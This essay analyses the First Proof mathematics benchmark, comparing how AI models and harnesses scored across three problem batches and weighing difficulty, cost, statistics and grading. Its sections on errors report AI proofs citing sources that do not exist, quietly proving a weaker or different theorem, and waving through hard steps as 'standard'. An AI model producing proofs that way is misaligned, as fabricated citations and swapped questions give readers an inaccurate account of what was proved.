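The actual screening was much milder than in the invented example. The organisers discarded only two candidates at this stage, both because the answer was close to existing literature. A model immediately reduced one problem to a known result. For the other, an AI search found a reference from which the result followed quickly, and the contributor asked to withdraw the problem. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have solved both, keeping them would have raised its score from 5 out of 10 (50%) to 7 out of 12 (58%).

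The organisers may also have filtered out problems the models could solve when they chose the final ten. Gilbert puts the number of candidates at about 20. Two were discarded, which would leave about 18 for the test and a separate public set. Abouzaid and colleagues say they looked for a balance of fields, locations, and difficulty and novelty as the contributors perceived them. They don't mention the models' results as a criterion. But if the models could solve three of the 18, someone choosing ten without regard to this would have missed all three only about 7% of the time. So either the models could solve very few of the candidates, or the organisers avoided the ones the models could solve. Gilbert mentions a contributor who found that the models could solve his problem once he had phrased it suitably, though it may have been one of the two discarded.

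The screening also left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because the contributors used only models whose providers agreed to keep no copy of the questions, and OpenAI did not offer it on those terms. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro later solved five of the ten problems, and it is the base model for both ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness. The screening therefore removed problems that were easy for these two systems only when a weaker model could solve them too.

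Thirty minutes was probably also too short. In the June test, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro averaged 39 minutes on the nine problems whose running times the organisers logged. And one failed attempt doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem.

According to Gilbert, the screening models did not query the web either, which led them to invent references. That may explain how Problem 2 passed a screening designed to catch nearby proofs. Three systems solved it in June by adapting a published paper, which a model without web access would have had to remember. However, people at the workshop had the impression that the models' proofs were more often correct without the web.

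### Longer proofs and new ideas

The higher page limit is weak evidence of difficulty. It sets a maximum, so a batch with an eight-page limit can still contain short proofs. Proof length also depends on how much a mathematician has to write down after finding the idea. Dariusz Kalociński and Theodore Slaman took several days to find the example that settles June's Problem 1, but describe the verification as elementary once one has the pattern of the argument.

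First Proof raised the page limit again in October, to 12 pages. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's public model both improved on their June scores, though both results came from newer models. Ansatz's AI graders judged that it fully solved nine problems in October, as in June. According to the figures in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, it used 922 million tokens on the June problems and fewer than 340 million on October's. Unless the team changed the underlying models between the two batches, the longer proofs were easier for Ansatz.

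The request for a nonstandard insight might have mattered more, but the contributors' descriptions suggest that they interpreted it loosely. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang called Problem 8 "an interesting technical proposition". For Problem 10, Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Zhiyuan Yang adapted an existing argument for groups to von Neumann algebras, where much of the work is in getting around steps that no longer hold. By contrast, Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy considered their argument for Problem 6 rather novel. Two systems solved Problem 6, and none solved Problem 8 or Problem 10. Asking for new ideas may therefore have made the batch harder for people without making it harder for AI.

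The headlines don't show whether the problems got harder. Scientific American called the second batch AI's "hardest math test yet" in June, but Howlett's February article had already called the first batch its "toughest".

### Problem 9 and other near neighbours

The first batch was not easy by human standards. OpenAI noted that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years, but thought an academic department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of them in a week. Both can be true, since a problem can stay open for years if hardly anyone works on it.

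The fields also changed. Of the subjects the organisers list, only algebraic combinatorics appears in both batches, although February's Problem 1 and June's Problem 5 both belong to the mathematics of random fields and equations. Neither company claimed to have solved the February problem, and ProofCouncil solved the June one. AI may have improved, or Martin Hairer's February problem may have been harder, but one problem per field is too few to tell.

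Both batches contained problems close to published work. The clearest example from February is Joe Kileel's Problem 9. Take $n$ matrices, each with three rows and four columns of generic numbers. Pick one row from each of four of them, $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$, with repeats allowed. Stack the rows into a $4 \times 4$ matrix and compute its determinant. Do this for every possible choice of rows, then multiply each determinant by a hidden non-zero factor $\lambda_{\alpha\beta\gamma\delta}$ that depends only on which matrices the rows came from. Kileel wanted polynomial equations in the resulting numbers that hold exactly when the factors split into a product:

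$$\lambda_{\alpha\beta\gamma\delta} = u_\alpha v_\beta w_\gamma x_\delta.$$

The equations must not depend on the original matrices, and their degree must not grow with $n$.

The solution arranges the numbers in a table:

1. Give the table one row for each possible first row of the determinant, which makes $3n$ rows, and one column for each choice of the other three.
2. A determinant is linear in its first row, which has four entries. Before anyone applies the hidden factors, every row of the table is therefore a combination of the same four rows, so the table has rank at most 4.
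3. If the factors split into a product, they only multiply whole rows and whole columns by non-zero numbers. This does not change the rank.
4. A table has rank at most 4 exactly when all its $5 \times 5$ determinants are zero. These conditions are polynomial equations of degree five, however large $n$ is.
5. Repeat this for the second, third and fourth rows of the determinant. The hard part is then to prove that only factors of the product form satisfy all the equations.

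In 2024, Kileel, Miao and Lerman published a theorem that covers the same question with three indices instead of four. Kileel said that a model that found and understood that paper would have a "warm-start".

Richard Schwartz's Problem 2 in June was also close to a published proof, but Schwartz had tried to make that proof harder to reuse. He replaced the smooth surfaces in his paper with surfaces made of flat triangles that may stretch and shrink, so that an AI system could not simply cite his theorem. It would have to find its own proof, or recognise that the paper was relevant and adapt the argument. June's Problem 1 also closely resembled published work. One referee thought that an expert who knew two particular lines of work well could solve it in a few hours. The two batches therefore do not clearly differ in how close their problems were to the existing literature.

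### Human effort and AI success

Before the test, each second-batch contributor had to write a statement about their problem that included an estimate of its difficulty. This table compares their estimates with the number of systems that passed and the amount ProofCouncil spent.

| Problem | Contributors' estimate | Systems that solved it | ProofCouncil's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Three to four hours | 4 | \$44 |
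| 1 | Several days | 3 | \$49 |
| 4 | About two weeks, part-time | 0 | \$951 |
| 10 | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 | \$673 |
| 5 | Four to five weeks | 1 | \$313 |
| 6 | Four to five months | 2 | No answer |
| 2 | Fairly quick with the published proof, perhaps years without it | 3 | \$86 |
| 3 | Hard to judge | 1 | \$712 |
| 8 | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 | \$321 |
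| 9 | No time given, but a fairly short proof once one knows a "trick" | 3 | \$36 |

Human effort predicts AI success only roughly. Six problems have an estimate of how long they took people, in hours, days, weeks or months. The two quickest, Problems 7 and 1, were the ones that most systems solved. Among the other four, the problems that took longer got more passes, with none on the two that took two or three weeks, one on the problem that took over a month and two on the one that took several months. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time on Problem 4 for two weeks, or three to four full days. Problem 1 took about as long, but three systems solved it and none solved Problem 4.

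One reason is that the estimates measure different things. Greene and McCoy's four to five months cover two attempts on the Neumann–Zagier conjecture, in 2020 and 2023, and Problem 6 is one result from that work. Guth's two weeks exclude his earlier research on the same kind of map, which his proof uses. Sucharit Sarkar and two colleagues spent most of their few hours on Problem 7 trying to prove a statement that turned out to be false, then found a counterexample almost immediately.

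People also need time to find collaborators. Jonathan Mattingly wrote that Problem 5 took the right mix of people, because some had the idea for proving uniqueness and others knew how to get the estimates. A language model has read about both subjects, which may be why ProofCouncil could solve a problem that kept three specialists busy for a month. But breadth doesn't always help, as no system identified Problem 3's link to the old conjecture in combinatorics, even though that problem also rewards wide knowledge.

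Payne and Wang were the only contributors to forecast how AI would do. They gave a sufficiently advanced system a 60–70% chance of seeing that the answer to Problem 8 is yes and constructing the right map, and a 40–50% chance of properly verifying that the map works. All four systems failed, which is consistent with the forecast. If each had an independent 45% chance at the verification, all four would fail only about 9% of the time, which would suggest the forecast was optimistic. But three of them ran on the same model, so they were likely to get stuck in the same place, and Momus had set out to prove the wrong answer.

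Later attempts suggest it was reasonable. In the Ansatz team's AI-graded tests, its own system and a rival harness called Danus both solved Problem 8. All four versions of Ansatz with a component removed, such as the separate verifier, also solved it, but none of them solved Problem 3 or Problem 4.

A system's spending on a problem seems to be a better guide to how hard the problem is for AI. ProofCouncil spent less than \$100 on each of Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, which at least three systems solved, and over \$300 on every other problem it answered. This is partly circular, because the harness stops spending when it accepts a proof. But another system, Ansatz, also used the most computation on Problems 3 and 4, which together took 65% of its tokens. Evidently some problems are fairly consistently hard for AI in ways the contributors' estimates do not capture. However, nobody can measure spending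 until after the test, and it would help to compare the batches only if the same system had attempted both.

### Systems tried on both batches

No system seems to have attempted both batches under the same conditions. Zhao and colleagues come closest with RMA, but they used Claude Opus 4.6 for the first batch and the newer Opus 4.8 for the second. Their blind graders judged eight of RMA's first-batch solutions correct and passed eight of its second-batch solutions.

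The grading also became more lenient. On the first batch, a solution counted as correct only if at least three experts all agreed that it had no substantive error or unresolved gap. On the second, a solution could pass with minor revisions. A better model and more lenient grading should both have raised RMA's second score, but it stayed at eight, which suggests that the second batch was harder for RMA.

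That inference has a weakness. Zhao and colleagues first published their paper in May, before the second batch came out, so they could have used the first batch while developing the harness. That might have made RMA better suited to the February problems, regardless of their difficulty. The team did take precautions against copying. Both Claude models had finished training before the relevant problems came out, and a person checked every web page RMA requested and rejected any that revealed a solution.

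A cleaner test would be to run the February model, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, on the June problems. OpenAI released it before either batch, so with web access off it would have no access to the answers. The computing would probably be cheap, but experts would have to grade the proofs. Testing ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the February problems would be less convincing, because those answers have been online since 13 February.

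If the older model solved $x$ of the June problems, the rise in public models' scores from two to five would split into two parts:

$$5 - 2 = (5 - x) - (2 - x).$$

The first bracket is the improvement between the models on the same problems, and the second is the number of points the older model lost because the problems were harder. If $x$ were 0, the models would have improved by five problems, but the scores would show a gain of only three because the June batch was harder. If $x$ were 2, the batches would be equally hard for the older model and the improvement would be three. If $x$ were 4, the June problems would be easier and the models would have improved by only one.

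The April screening points to a low $x$, but it would also distort this test. The organisers ended up with problems that several models had already failed, so a model of similar ability would probably do badly on them and make its successor look better by comparison. In the invented example, the newer model leads by 25 percentage points on all 20 candidates and by 42 points on the 12 left after screening. To measure the improvement fairly, the organisers would have to give both models every candidate, including those a model had already solved.

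## Which systems improved, and by how much?

OpenAI's public models show the clearest improvement. Without an outside harness, they solved at most two problems in February, five in June and seven in October. ProofCouncil, the best harness, solved six in June and nine in October. No internal system has a second score to compare with its February score, so outsiders cannot measure how much those systems improved.

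### Public models without a harness

The February total of two slightly overstates the models' performance, because Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Solutions and Comments*, discuss only the best answers they could get from either model.

A stricter comparison uses only OpenAI's public models. Both February models solved Problem 10, so ChatGPT 5.2 Pro solved either one or two problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five in June, or presumably four without its retry on Problem 6. It therefore solved two to four more problems than ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

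There is no equivalent comparison for Google. Its Gemini 3.0 Deep Think took part in the February test, but the only June entry with a Google base model was Momus, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and whose run was corrupted. Anthropic's models were in neither test, except among the advisers ProofCouncil could consult in June. The rise from two to five is therefore evidence about OpenAI's models, but little evidence about AI companies in general.

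### What ten problems can support

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check whether a gap between two small groups could easily be luck. It starts from a table of the results:

| | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| February, public models | 2 | 8 |
| June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 |

If neither the models nor the difficulty had changed, the seven successes could have fallen on any seven of the twenty problems with equal probability. The chance that exactly $k$ of them fall in June is

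$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{7-k}}{\binom{20}{7}}.$$

This gives probabilities of 14.6% for five, 2.7% for six and 0.2% for seven, which add up to the 17% chance given earlier for a rise at least as big as the real one. A two-sided test also counts equally large falls, such as a drop from five to two. These are just as unlikely, so the probability doubles, giving a $p$-value of about 0.35.

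Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if its $p$-value is below 0.05. ChatGPT solved two problems in February, so it would have needed to solve eight in June to reach that threshold; seven would give 0.07. With only ten problems in each batch, a model could improve a great deal without the difference being statistically significant. The $p$-value of 0.35 is therefore poor evidence either that the models improved or that they stayed the same.

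Using different problems also weakens the comparison. If ChatGPT had solved nine in June, the $p$-value would have been about 0.005, and luck would be an unlikely explanation. But the test could not distinguish a better model from easier problems, and the April screening makes it doubtful that the batches were equally hard.

Running both models on the same ten problems would remove differences in difficulty, but the sample would still be small. Only problems that one model solved and the other did not would count in the comparison. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any such problem. The newer model would need to win six out of six for the two-sided $p$-value to fall below 0.05, since five out of five gives 0.06.

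### Internal systems

In February, the companies' private systems solved five or six problems, compared with two for public systems. These results support Scientific American's description of the companies' internal efforts as "vastly outperforming their public models", even after some allowance for OpenAI's human help and Google DeepMind's choice between two answers.

The June results include no scores to compare with those, because the entry rules excluded unreleased systems such as Aletheia and the full Claude Mythos. Abouzaid and colleagues explain that they wanted to inform mathematicians about systems they could in principle use, "given sufficient funding". They also wanted to publish the code and logs, which a company could hardly agree to for an unreleased model. Google and Anthropic could have entered their public models, but Castelvecchi notes that OpenAI was the only big company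 to take part.

Castelvecchi expected the absent companies to try the June problems informally once they were public, but no company appears to have published an internal system's score on them. The organisers also planned a separate set of problems for anyone to attempt over the summer, starting with two on 17 June. They asked entrants for complete transcripts but said they would not formally verify who did the work or whether the proofs were right. An internal system's success on those problems would be interesting but anecdotal, with much the same weaknesses as the February results.

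The closest available comparison is between two OpenAI models. An internal model produced five likely solutions in February with some human help, and a public model produced five in June without any. If the two batches were about equally hard, the model OpenAI was selling in June was roughly as capable as its internal model from February. This remains a guess because no public OpenAI model has since attempted the February problems under controlled conditions.

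### What the June harnesses added

Three of the June entries put a harness around a public model. Their bills differed enormously from ChatGPT's:

| System | Total cost | Passes | Cost per pass | Text generated, in millions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | \$117 | 5 | \$23 | 0.5 |
| ProofCouncil | \$3,186 | 6 | \$531 | 18.9 |
| UCLA harness | \$4,799 | 5 | \$960 | 20.1 |
| Momus | \$1,014 | 1 | \$1,014 | 78.4 |

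The last column includes the models' hidden reasoning. Momus generated four times as much text as ProofCouncil but got only one pass, so generating more text is evidently not enough to solve problems. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated Momus's cost from Google's list prices. The other three costs are the amounts actually billed.

The same test included ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own and two systems that used it as their main model, ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness. Comparing either system with the model alone is useful because it keeps the problems and the main model the same, which no comparison between February and June can do.

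Leaving out Problem 6, ProofCouncil gained two passes over ChatGPT, on Problems 3 and 5, for an extra \$3,080, or \$1,540 each.

ProofCouncil spent most of that money, \$1,945, on Problems 4, 8 and 10, where it did not pass. It spent \$1,025 on Problems 3 and 5, and about \$215 on the four problems that ChatGPT also solved. A mathematician with one hard problem can't know beforehand which group it belongs to, so the average cost is a better guide to the cost of a success than the amount spent on a single problem that was solved.

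UCLA's harness gained no passes, though running it on the five problems that ChatGPT solved for \$57 cost \$1,965. It got a better verdict than ChatGPT on Problem 8 and a worse one on Problem 10.

A harness may or may not help, and ProofCouncil's two-problem gain should be interpreted cautiously. If the harness made no difference, ProofCouncil would still have a one-in-four chance of winning both problems on which the two systems differed. One of them was the coin problem, where ProofCouncil passed with a partial answer. ChatGPT's prompt required a complete proof, which is a bad instruction for a problem that may be too hard for anyone to solve fully. Telling ChatGPT that partial results were welcome would have taken almost no effort and might have recovered some of the difference.

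Problem 5 is better evidence for the harness, because ProofCouncil found a complete proof and ChatGPT's attempt failed at the hardest step. According to *ProofCouncil*, the agent that does calculations and searches the literature was most active on Problems 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10. In several cases it found counterexamples to claims in a draft, which gave the author specific errors to fix. But ProofCouncil still failed on three of those five problems. The team concluded that this agent helps most once a draft contains concrete claims to check, and less when the system needs a new strategy.

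For the price of ProofCouncil's run, the organisers could have run ChatGPT on all ten problems 27 times, but nobody tried this. If ChatGPT had a 10% chance of solving Problem 5 on each attempt, it would have a 94% chance of solving it at least once in 27 attempts. A person or a system would then have to identify the correct proof, and much of what a harness does is this kind of checking. Without such a run, it isn't clear how much of ProofCouncil's gain came from its design and how much from having more attempts.

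The team's practice runs suggest that the repeated criticism helped. They had ChatGPT 5.5 Pro review the logs, and it judged that some proofs were completed only after several rounds of feedback. They warn that this is only one model's reading. They also suggest running several author–critic pairs in parallel, so that the system doesn't spend its whole budget patching one proof that won't work, but that would cost even more.

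### The third batch

The October test is the natural sequel to June's. The organisers again ran public models and harnesses themselves, with 24 hours for ten unpublished problems and no human input, and thirty experts again judged the anonymous solutions. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five entries. The scores here are those that *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* takes from the organisers' report:

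| System | Developer | Main models | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Team led by Tim Gehrunger | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no harness | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | Team led by Yuanjie Ren | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Team led by Zhengyang Zhang | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The organisers raised the page limit for human proofs from eight to 12 and replaced the four verdicts with scores. Referees marked each solution from −1 to 1 for correctness, and separately for its writing and its credit to earlier work. A solution counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. A system that gave no answer got zero.

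The negative marks were meant to discourage bluffing. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should answer only when it is more likely than not to be right. Siege withheld the most answers, five of ten, and got three of the other five right. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right, so its submitted answers were correct more often than Siege's. But the count of correct solutions treats a withheld answer the same as a wrong one, so it understates how Siege did under the actual scoring.

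The change in scoring also makes a one-problem difference between June and October hard to interpret. In June, the editors read the reports and decided whether a gap was small enough for a specialist to fix without further review. In October, the scores were averaged without that judgment. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 on one problem, which is what two full marks and a zero would average to. June's editors might have accepted or rejected that proof.

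On the official verdicts ProofCouncil gained three problems between June and October, or two if it gets credit for Problem 6, as First Proof assumes. OpenAI's model gained two. The costs fell as well:

| | June | October | Cost per correct solution, June | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | \$117 | \$36 | \$23 | \$5 |
| ProofCouncil | \$3,186 | \$1,888 | \$531 | \$210 |

OpenAI's October entry solved more problems than its June entry for less than a third of the money. Only the June entry was a Pro model, and the problems were different, so the fall in cost cannot be attributed to any one cause. Higher spending, however, does not explain the higher score.

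Adding October strengthens the case for progress in public models. Comparing February's two successes with October's seven gives a $p$-value of 0.07 on Fisher's test. If the fourteen successes from all three batches were scattered at random over the thirty problems, the first and third batches would differ by five or more about 4.5% of the time. This evidence is borderline, and it assumes the batches were equally hard. If the later batches were harder, as the June one probably was for AI, the scores understate the improvement.

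ProofCouncil again solved two more problems than the bare model. It solved three that GPT-6 Astra missed and missed one that GPT-6 Astra solved. Across June and October, leaving out the problem lost to server errors, ProofCouncil alone solved five and the bare model alone solved one. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 22% of the time. Similarly, in February, Aletheia A solved four problems with a base model that Google had also released to the public, while the best public answers in the organisers' test solved two, also a gap of two. The organisers may have tested a slightly different version of that model.

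The results do not show that a harness generally adds about two solved problems. MerLean also called GPT-6 Astra, but it solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did with a single prompt. MerLean used a second OpenAI model too, so its harness may not explain the whole difference. In June, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's own entry used the same model, but in October ProofCouncil could use GPT-6 Astra Pro and OpenAI's entry could not, so part of ProofCouncil's lead that month may be due to the model.

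The name ProofCouncil also refers to two different systems, because by October the team had new members and had replaced the main model and the Claude adviser. *From Solvers to Research* recommends evaluating the whole "versioned workflow", meaning the combination of models, tools, spending and human intervention that produced a result. On that view, the rise to nine reflects the difference between what one team could build in June and in October, and the gain can't be divided neatly between better models and a better harness.

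Humanize was the first entry in First Proof to use an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model, Kimi K3, over the summer. Humanize cost about \$2,000 in total to run, and every solution it submitted had major errors. The reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, OpenAI's leading model of December 2025, which solved one or two problems in the organisers' February test.

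That would put the best open-weight system at least ten months behind in research mathematics. In May, the research group Epoch AI measured a lag of about four months across general benchmarks. The ten-month estimate is based on the reviewers' impressions, because GPT 5.2 Pro was not included in the October test. A model can also do worse in a harness than on its own, as MerLean shows, so a different team might have got better results from Kimi K3. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in the next batch to find out how they fail.

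### Later attempts at the June problems

The remaining way to measure progress is to give newer systems the old problems, which keeps the difficulty fixed. Ansatz, for example, is a UCLA harness that received ten out of ten on the June batch from its AI graders. Several of the people behind it also built the UCLA harness that scored five in June. If those grades are right, the group doubled its score on the same problems in about three months.

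But the conditions were much easier. The team ran Ansatz from 13 to 17 September with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as its ten "workers" and the verifier that checked their claims. Ansatz initially had up to about six and a half hours per problem and fully solved eight, according to its own verifier. The team then let it continue on the other two without a time limit. It solved Larry Guth's Problem 4 after an operator made it stop and reconsider its overall approach. It worked on the coin problem for about another 27 hours but didn't get past a partial answer.

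Eight is therefore the fairer number to compare with June's six, although no human referee checked it. The June answers and referee reports had also been public for three months, so the designers could have learned from how their previous harness failed.

In one of the team's experiments, a separate verifier found mistakes that workers had missed in their own claims. The team ran a version of Ansatz in which each worker reviewed its own claims, using the same instructions as the separate verifier. The workers rejected three of 831 claims. When a fresh copy of the verifier re-examined 206 of the claims they had accepted, it rejected 20, and the team withdrew that version's solution to Problem 5 as a result. The 206 claims were not a random sample, so the overall error rate can't be estimated from them. The verifier in the main run was also a language model, and a specialist might likewise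 have found more mistakes in the proofs it accepted.

Some of the results do look sensible. The team also reports a "Plain" set-up, a single response with no harness, which passed Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, the same four that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved in June before its retry. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed those four and Problems 5 and 6, and the rival harness Danus passed all six and Problem 8. If the AI graders were accepting everything, the plain model would presumably have scored higher than it did with human referees.

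The team also removed parts of Ansatz to see what mattered. These versions had five workers instead of ten:

| Version of Ansatz | Problems passed |
|---|---|
| Plain notebook in place of the linked record of proved claims | 8 |
| No map of plans and dead ends, and no agent to maintain it | 7 |
| Workers check their own claims | 6 |
| No outside advice on strategy | 6 |

All four matched or beat June's best official score. This suggests that the newer model and longer running time account for a good part of the improvement, whatever the harness's design contributes. The team notes that the full system also had different stopping rules, so the gap between its score and these four does not measure how much each part contributes.

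RMA, the harness whose makers had people grade its solutions blind, passed eight of the June problems with Claude Opus 4.8. Ansatz also passed eight on its first attempt. These results make it likely that systems available by the autumn could do better on the June batch than any of the four official entrants did. How much better is uncertain, because the new proofs were judged by other graders and the June referees have seen none of them.

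Ansatz also attempted the October problems, and its verifier accepted its solutions to nine of the ten. Human referees passed ProofCouncil's solutions to the same nine. Ansatz did not solve the tenth, though it used 83 million tokens on it, more than on any other problem in that run. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 on that problem, and its run on all ten cost \$36.

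## What the scores say about AI in mathematical research

A First Proof pass shows that an AI system can prove a short, precisely stated theorem whose proof nobody has published. How much that shows about research depends on how much work the contributor did before writing the question.

### Why a pass matters

Mathematicians needed these results. Abouzaid and colleagues list six of the ten June problems as parts of papers the contributors were still writing. In the February paper, they say that identifying that batch's lemmas as crucial steps in larger works took significant effort. A system that proves such lemmas on request would save people time. The three contributors to Problem 5 needed four to five weeks for their proof, and ProofCouncil produced a different one for \$313.

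The organisers also single out Problems 3, 5 and 9 as cases where AI systems found arguments different from the human ones, which is hard to explain as retrieval.

A correct AI proof can be less useful than a human one. On Problem 6, ChatGPT followed the same general strategy as the contributors, but a referee thought its proof had "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Mohammed Abouzaid wrote his own proof of February's Problem 8 so that experts could easily extend it to other spaces of any dimension. He thought the calculations needed to repair the AI proofs would become extremely burdensome in any such extension. First Proof gives no credit for this kind of usefulness.

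### What the contributors had already done

Before any AI system saw a problem, a mathematician had found a statement worth proving, determined whether it was true and learned that the proof fits in a few pages. Problem 9, for example, concerns numbers labelled by partitions, which are ways of writing a whole number as a sum. Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer asked only about partitions with a "hook" shape, a case that a trick from Lentfer's doctoral work makes manageable. A researcher starting from the general question would first have to discover that hooks are worth trying.

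Researchers also don't know in advance whether a question has an answer within reach, whereas the organisers told the models in their February prompts that each one did.

Telling a system which answer to prove may help less than expected. Four of the June problems (2, 4, 6 and 10) state the theorem and ask for a proof, while the other six leave the answer open. At least one system solved two of the four and five of the six. The open answers were not trivial to guess, since Momus tried to prove the wrong one on Problems 1 and 8. But with so few problems, the stated theorems may have been harder to prove.

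In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Tamara Kolda argues that the mathematician's main role is judgment, such as deciding what to ask and which theorems to prove. Much of her own work is turning vague requests into specific mathematical questions. She has often brought in collaborators to answer them, and she values collaborators partly because they may tell her she is asking the wrong question. The AI systems tested in First Proof did not need to do that, because the contributors had already checked that the questions were good.

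### Problem 2: the shortest Möbius band

A paper Möbius band is a strip of paper, one unit wide and $\beta$ units long, given a half twist and joined at the ends. This is easy with a long strip but becomes impossible if the strip is too short. In 1977 Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that $\beta$ has to be greater than $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. Schwartz proved the conjecture in *The Optimal Paper Moebius Band* (2023).

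In the First Proof version, the strip is made of flat triangles. Each triangle has one side along the edge of the strip and two sides that cross the strip. A map into three-dimensional space must shorten the side along the edge and lengthen the two crossing sides, and the finished band may not pass through itself. The task is to prove that $\sqrt{3}$ is the exact lower limit for $\beta$.

These rules also make other crossing segments longer. Suppose the crossing sides have lengths $a$ and $c$, and the side along the edge has length $b$. A segment from the opposite corner to a point a fraction $s$ of the way along that side has squared length

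$$(1-s)a^2 + sc^2 - s(1-s)b^2.$$

This increases when $a$ and $c$ grow and $b$ shrinks.

The proof that $\beta$ must exceed $\sqrt{3}$ then goes as follows:

1. Use a variant of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a standard result in topology, to find two segments across the strip whose images in space lie in one plane, at right angles, without crossing. Schwartz calls this a T-pattern. One of the images lies entirely on one side of the line through the other. Call that segment $B$, like the stem of the letter, and the other one $T$.
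2. A Möbius band has only one edge, a loop of length $2\beta$. The loop meets the ends of $T$ and $B$ alternately, which divides it into four arcs. If $T$ leans sideways by $t$ as it crosses the strip, the two arcs that meet at the end of $B$ nearer to the line through $T$ have total length $\beta + t$. The two that meet at the far end have total length $\beta - t$. Here $t$ may be negative.
3. $T$ has length $\sqrt{1+t^2}$ in the strip and is longer in space, while the arcs are shorter in space. The arcs at the near end of $B$ form a path between the ends of $T$, so $\beta + t > \sqrt{1+t^2}$.
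4. $B$ is at least one unit long in the strip and longer in space, so its far end is more than one unit from the line through $T$. The arcs there have to reach that far and come back, which gives $\beta - t > \sqrt{5+t^2}$.

Together, steps 3 and 4 give

$$\beta > \sqrt{1+t^2} - t \quad\text{and}\quad \beta > \sqrt{5+t^2} + t.$$

As $t$ increases, the first bound falls and the second rises. Both equal $\sqrt{3}$ at $t = -1/\sqrt{3}$, so for any other $t$ one of them is larger than $\sqrt{3}$.

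This is undergraduate mathematics, but it is easy to get wrong. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Professor Richard Schwartz proves 50-year-old Möbius strip conjecture in preprint paper* (2023), Schwartz recalled a "stupid error" in a 2021 attempt that produced a parallelogram instead of a trapezoid. The error went unnoticed for years, and correcting it solved the conjecture.

The other half of Problem 2 is to show that every length just above $\sqrt{3}$ is possible. ProofCouncil built a band from six triangles, a construction that surprised and impressed the referees. ChatGPT and UCLA's harness approximated a known smooth band with triangles, an approach that one referee of UCLA's solution found inelegant.

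All three took the first half from Schwartz's article. Only ChatGPT cited it, but only as background for the second half. Momus tried to apply Schwartz's published theorem directly, but the theorem is about paper that keeps its lengths, and Schwartz's changes to the problem had ruled out that approach.

### Does adapting a proof count as research?

Mathematicians constantly translate proofs into new settings, as the three systems did here. AI systems can't always do this, since the contributors' solution to Problem 10 is also an adaptation and none of the four systems managed it. Kolda was impressed that AI systems can often find a solution even when the literature uses different terminology or the pieces are spread across several sources.

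The hard part of the Möbius band problem was finding a way to use the twist in a geometric argument, and Schwartz had already done that. He wrote before the test that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own, but no system produced one.

The passes on Problem 2 are good evidence that AI systems can adapt a proof, which is a real research skill, but not that any of them could have found the T-pattern. The missing citations make it harder for a reader to tell adapting a proof from finding a new idea. Kolda had the same difficulty in February, when she began to suspect a published source only because two AI answers to her problem were so similar.

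### Errors in February and June

The main kinds of error appeared in both batches.

| Error | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Lemmas and a paper that do not exist (Problem 5) | A theorem attributed to Larry Guth (Problem 4) |
| Hard step treated as standard | A false "standard" existence result (Problem 2) | Vague "standard arguments" at the crucial step (Problem 8) |
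| Different problem solved | A similar question with a published answer (Problem 3) | A weaker theorem that follows from known facts (Problem 4) |

On February's Problem 3, some answers replaced Lauren Williams's polynomials with simpler related ones, for which she and two colleagues had already published a suitable Markov chain. In June, UCLA's harness was the main system to change the question. Besides the weaker theorem on Problem 4, it did so on Problem 5, which asked whether there could be a second equilibrium besides a known one. The harness proved only that the known one exists, though its answer acknowledged the gap.

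In all five of its failed June solutions, including the one with the invented theorem, ChatGPT relied on a citation for a step it needed to prove. On Problem 8, for example, it cited important books and papers unrelated to the claim.

Someone reading a proof from this model should therefore probably look up the sources for the hardest step first. That step may be hard to spot. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI solutions often covered easy steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the difficult ones. UCLA's otherwise correct solution to Problem 9, for example, includes an explanation that $(d-1)-b = d-b-1$.

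A specialist can sometimes reject an AI proof without finding the faulty line, by recognizing that its approach could not work however carefully the model filled in the details. Nikhil Srivastava pointed out that ChatGPT's February attempt at Problem 4 never used the fact that the polynomials have real roots, although the inequality is false without it. Shmuel Weinberger knew of examples that have every property the AI proofs of Problem 7 relied on, but for which the conclusion fails.

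### October's scores for credit and writing

First Proof reports that the October referees found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's ten. In June, only one of ChatGPT's ten solutions and three of ProofCouncil's nine had no citation problems flagged by the referees. These criteria aren't quite the same, but both systems seem to have improved considerably.

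Their writing was more uneven. According to *From Solvers to Research*, ProofCouncil got full marks for exposition on four solutions, but about a third of its solutions had negative average scores. A mathematician who wanted to publish its correct proofs of nine of the ten problems would still have had a lot of rewriting to do.

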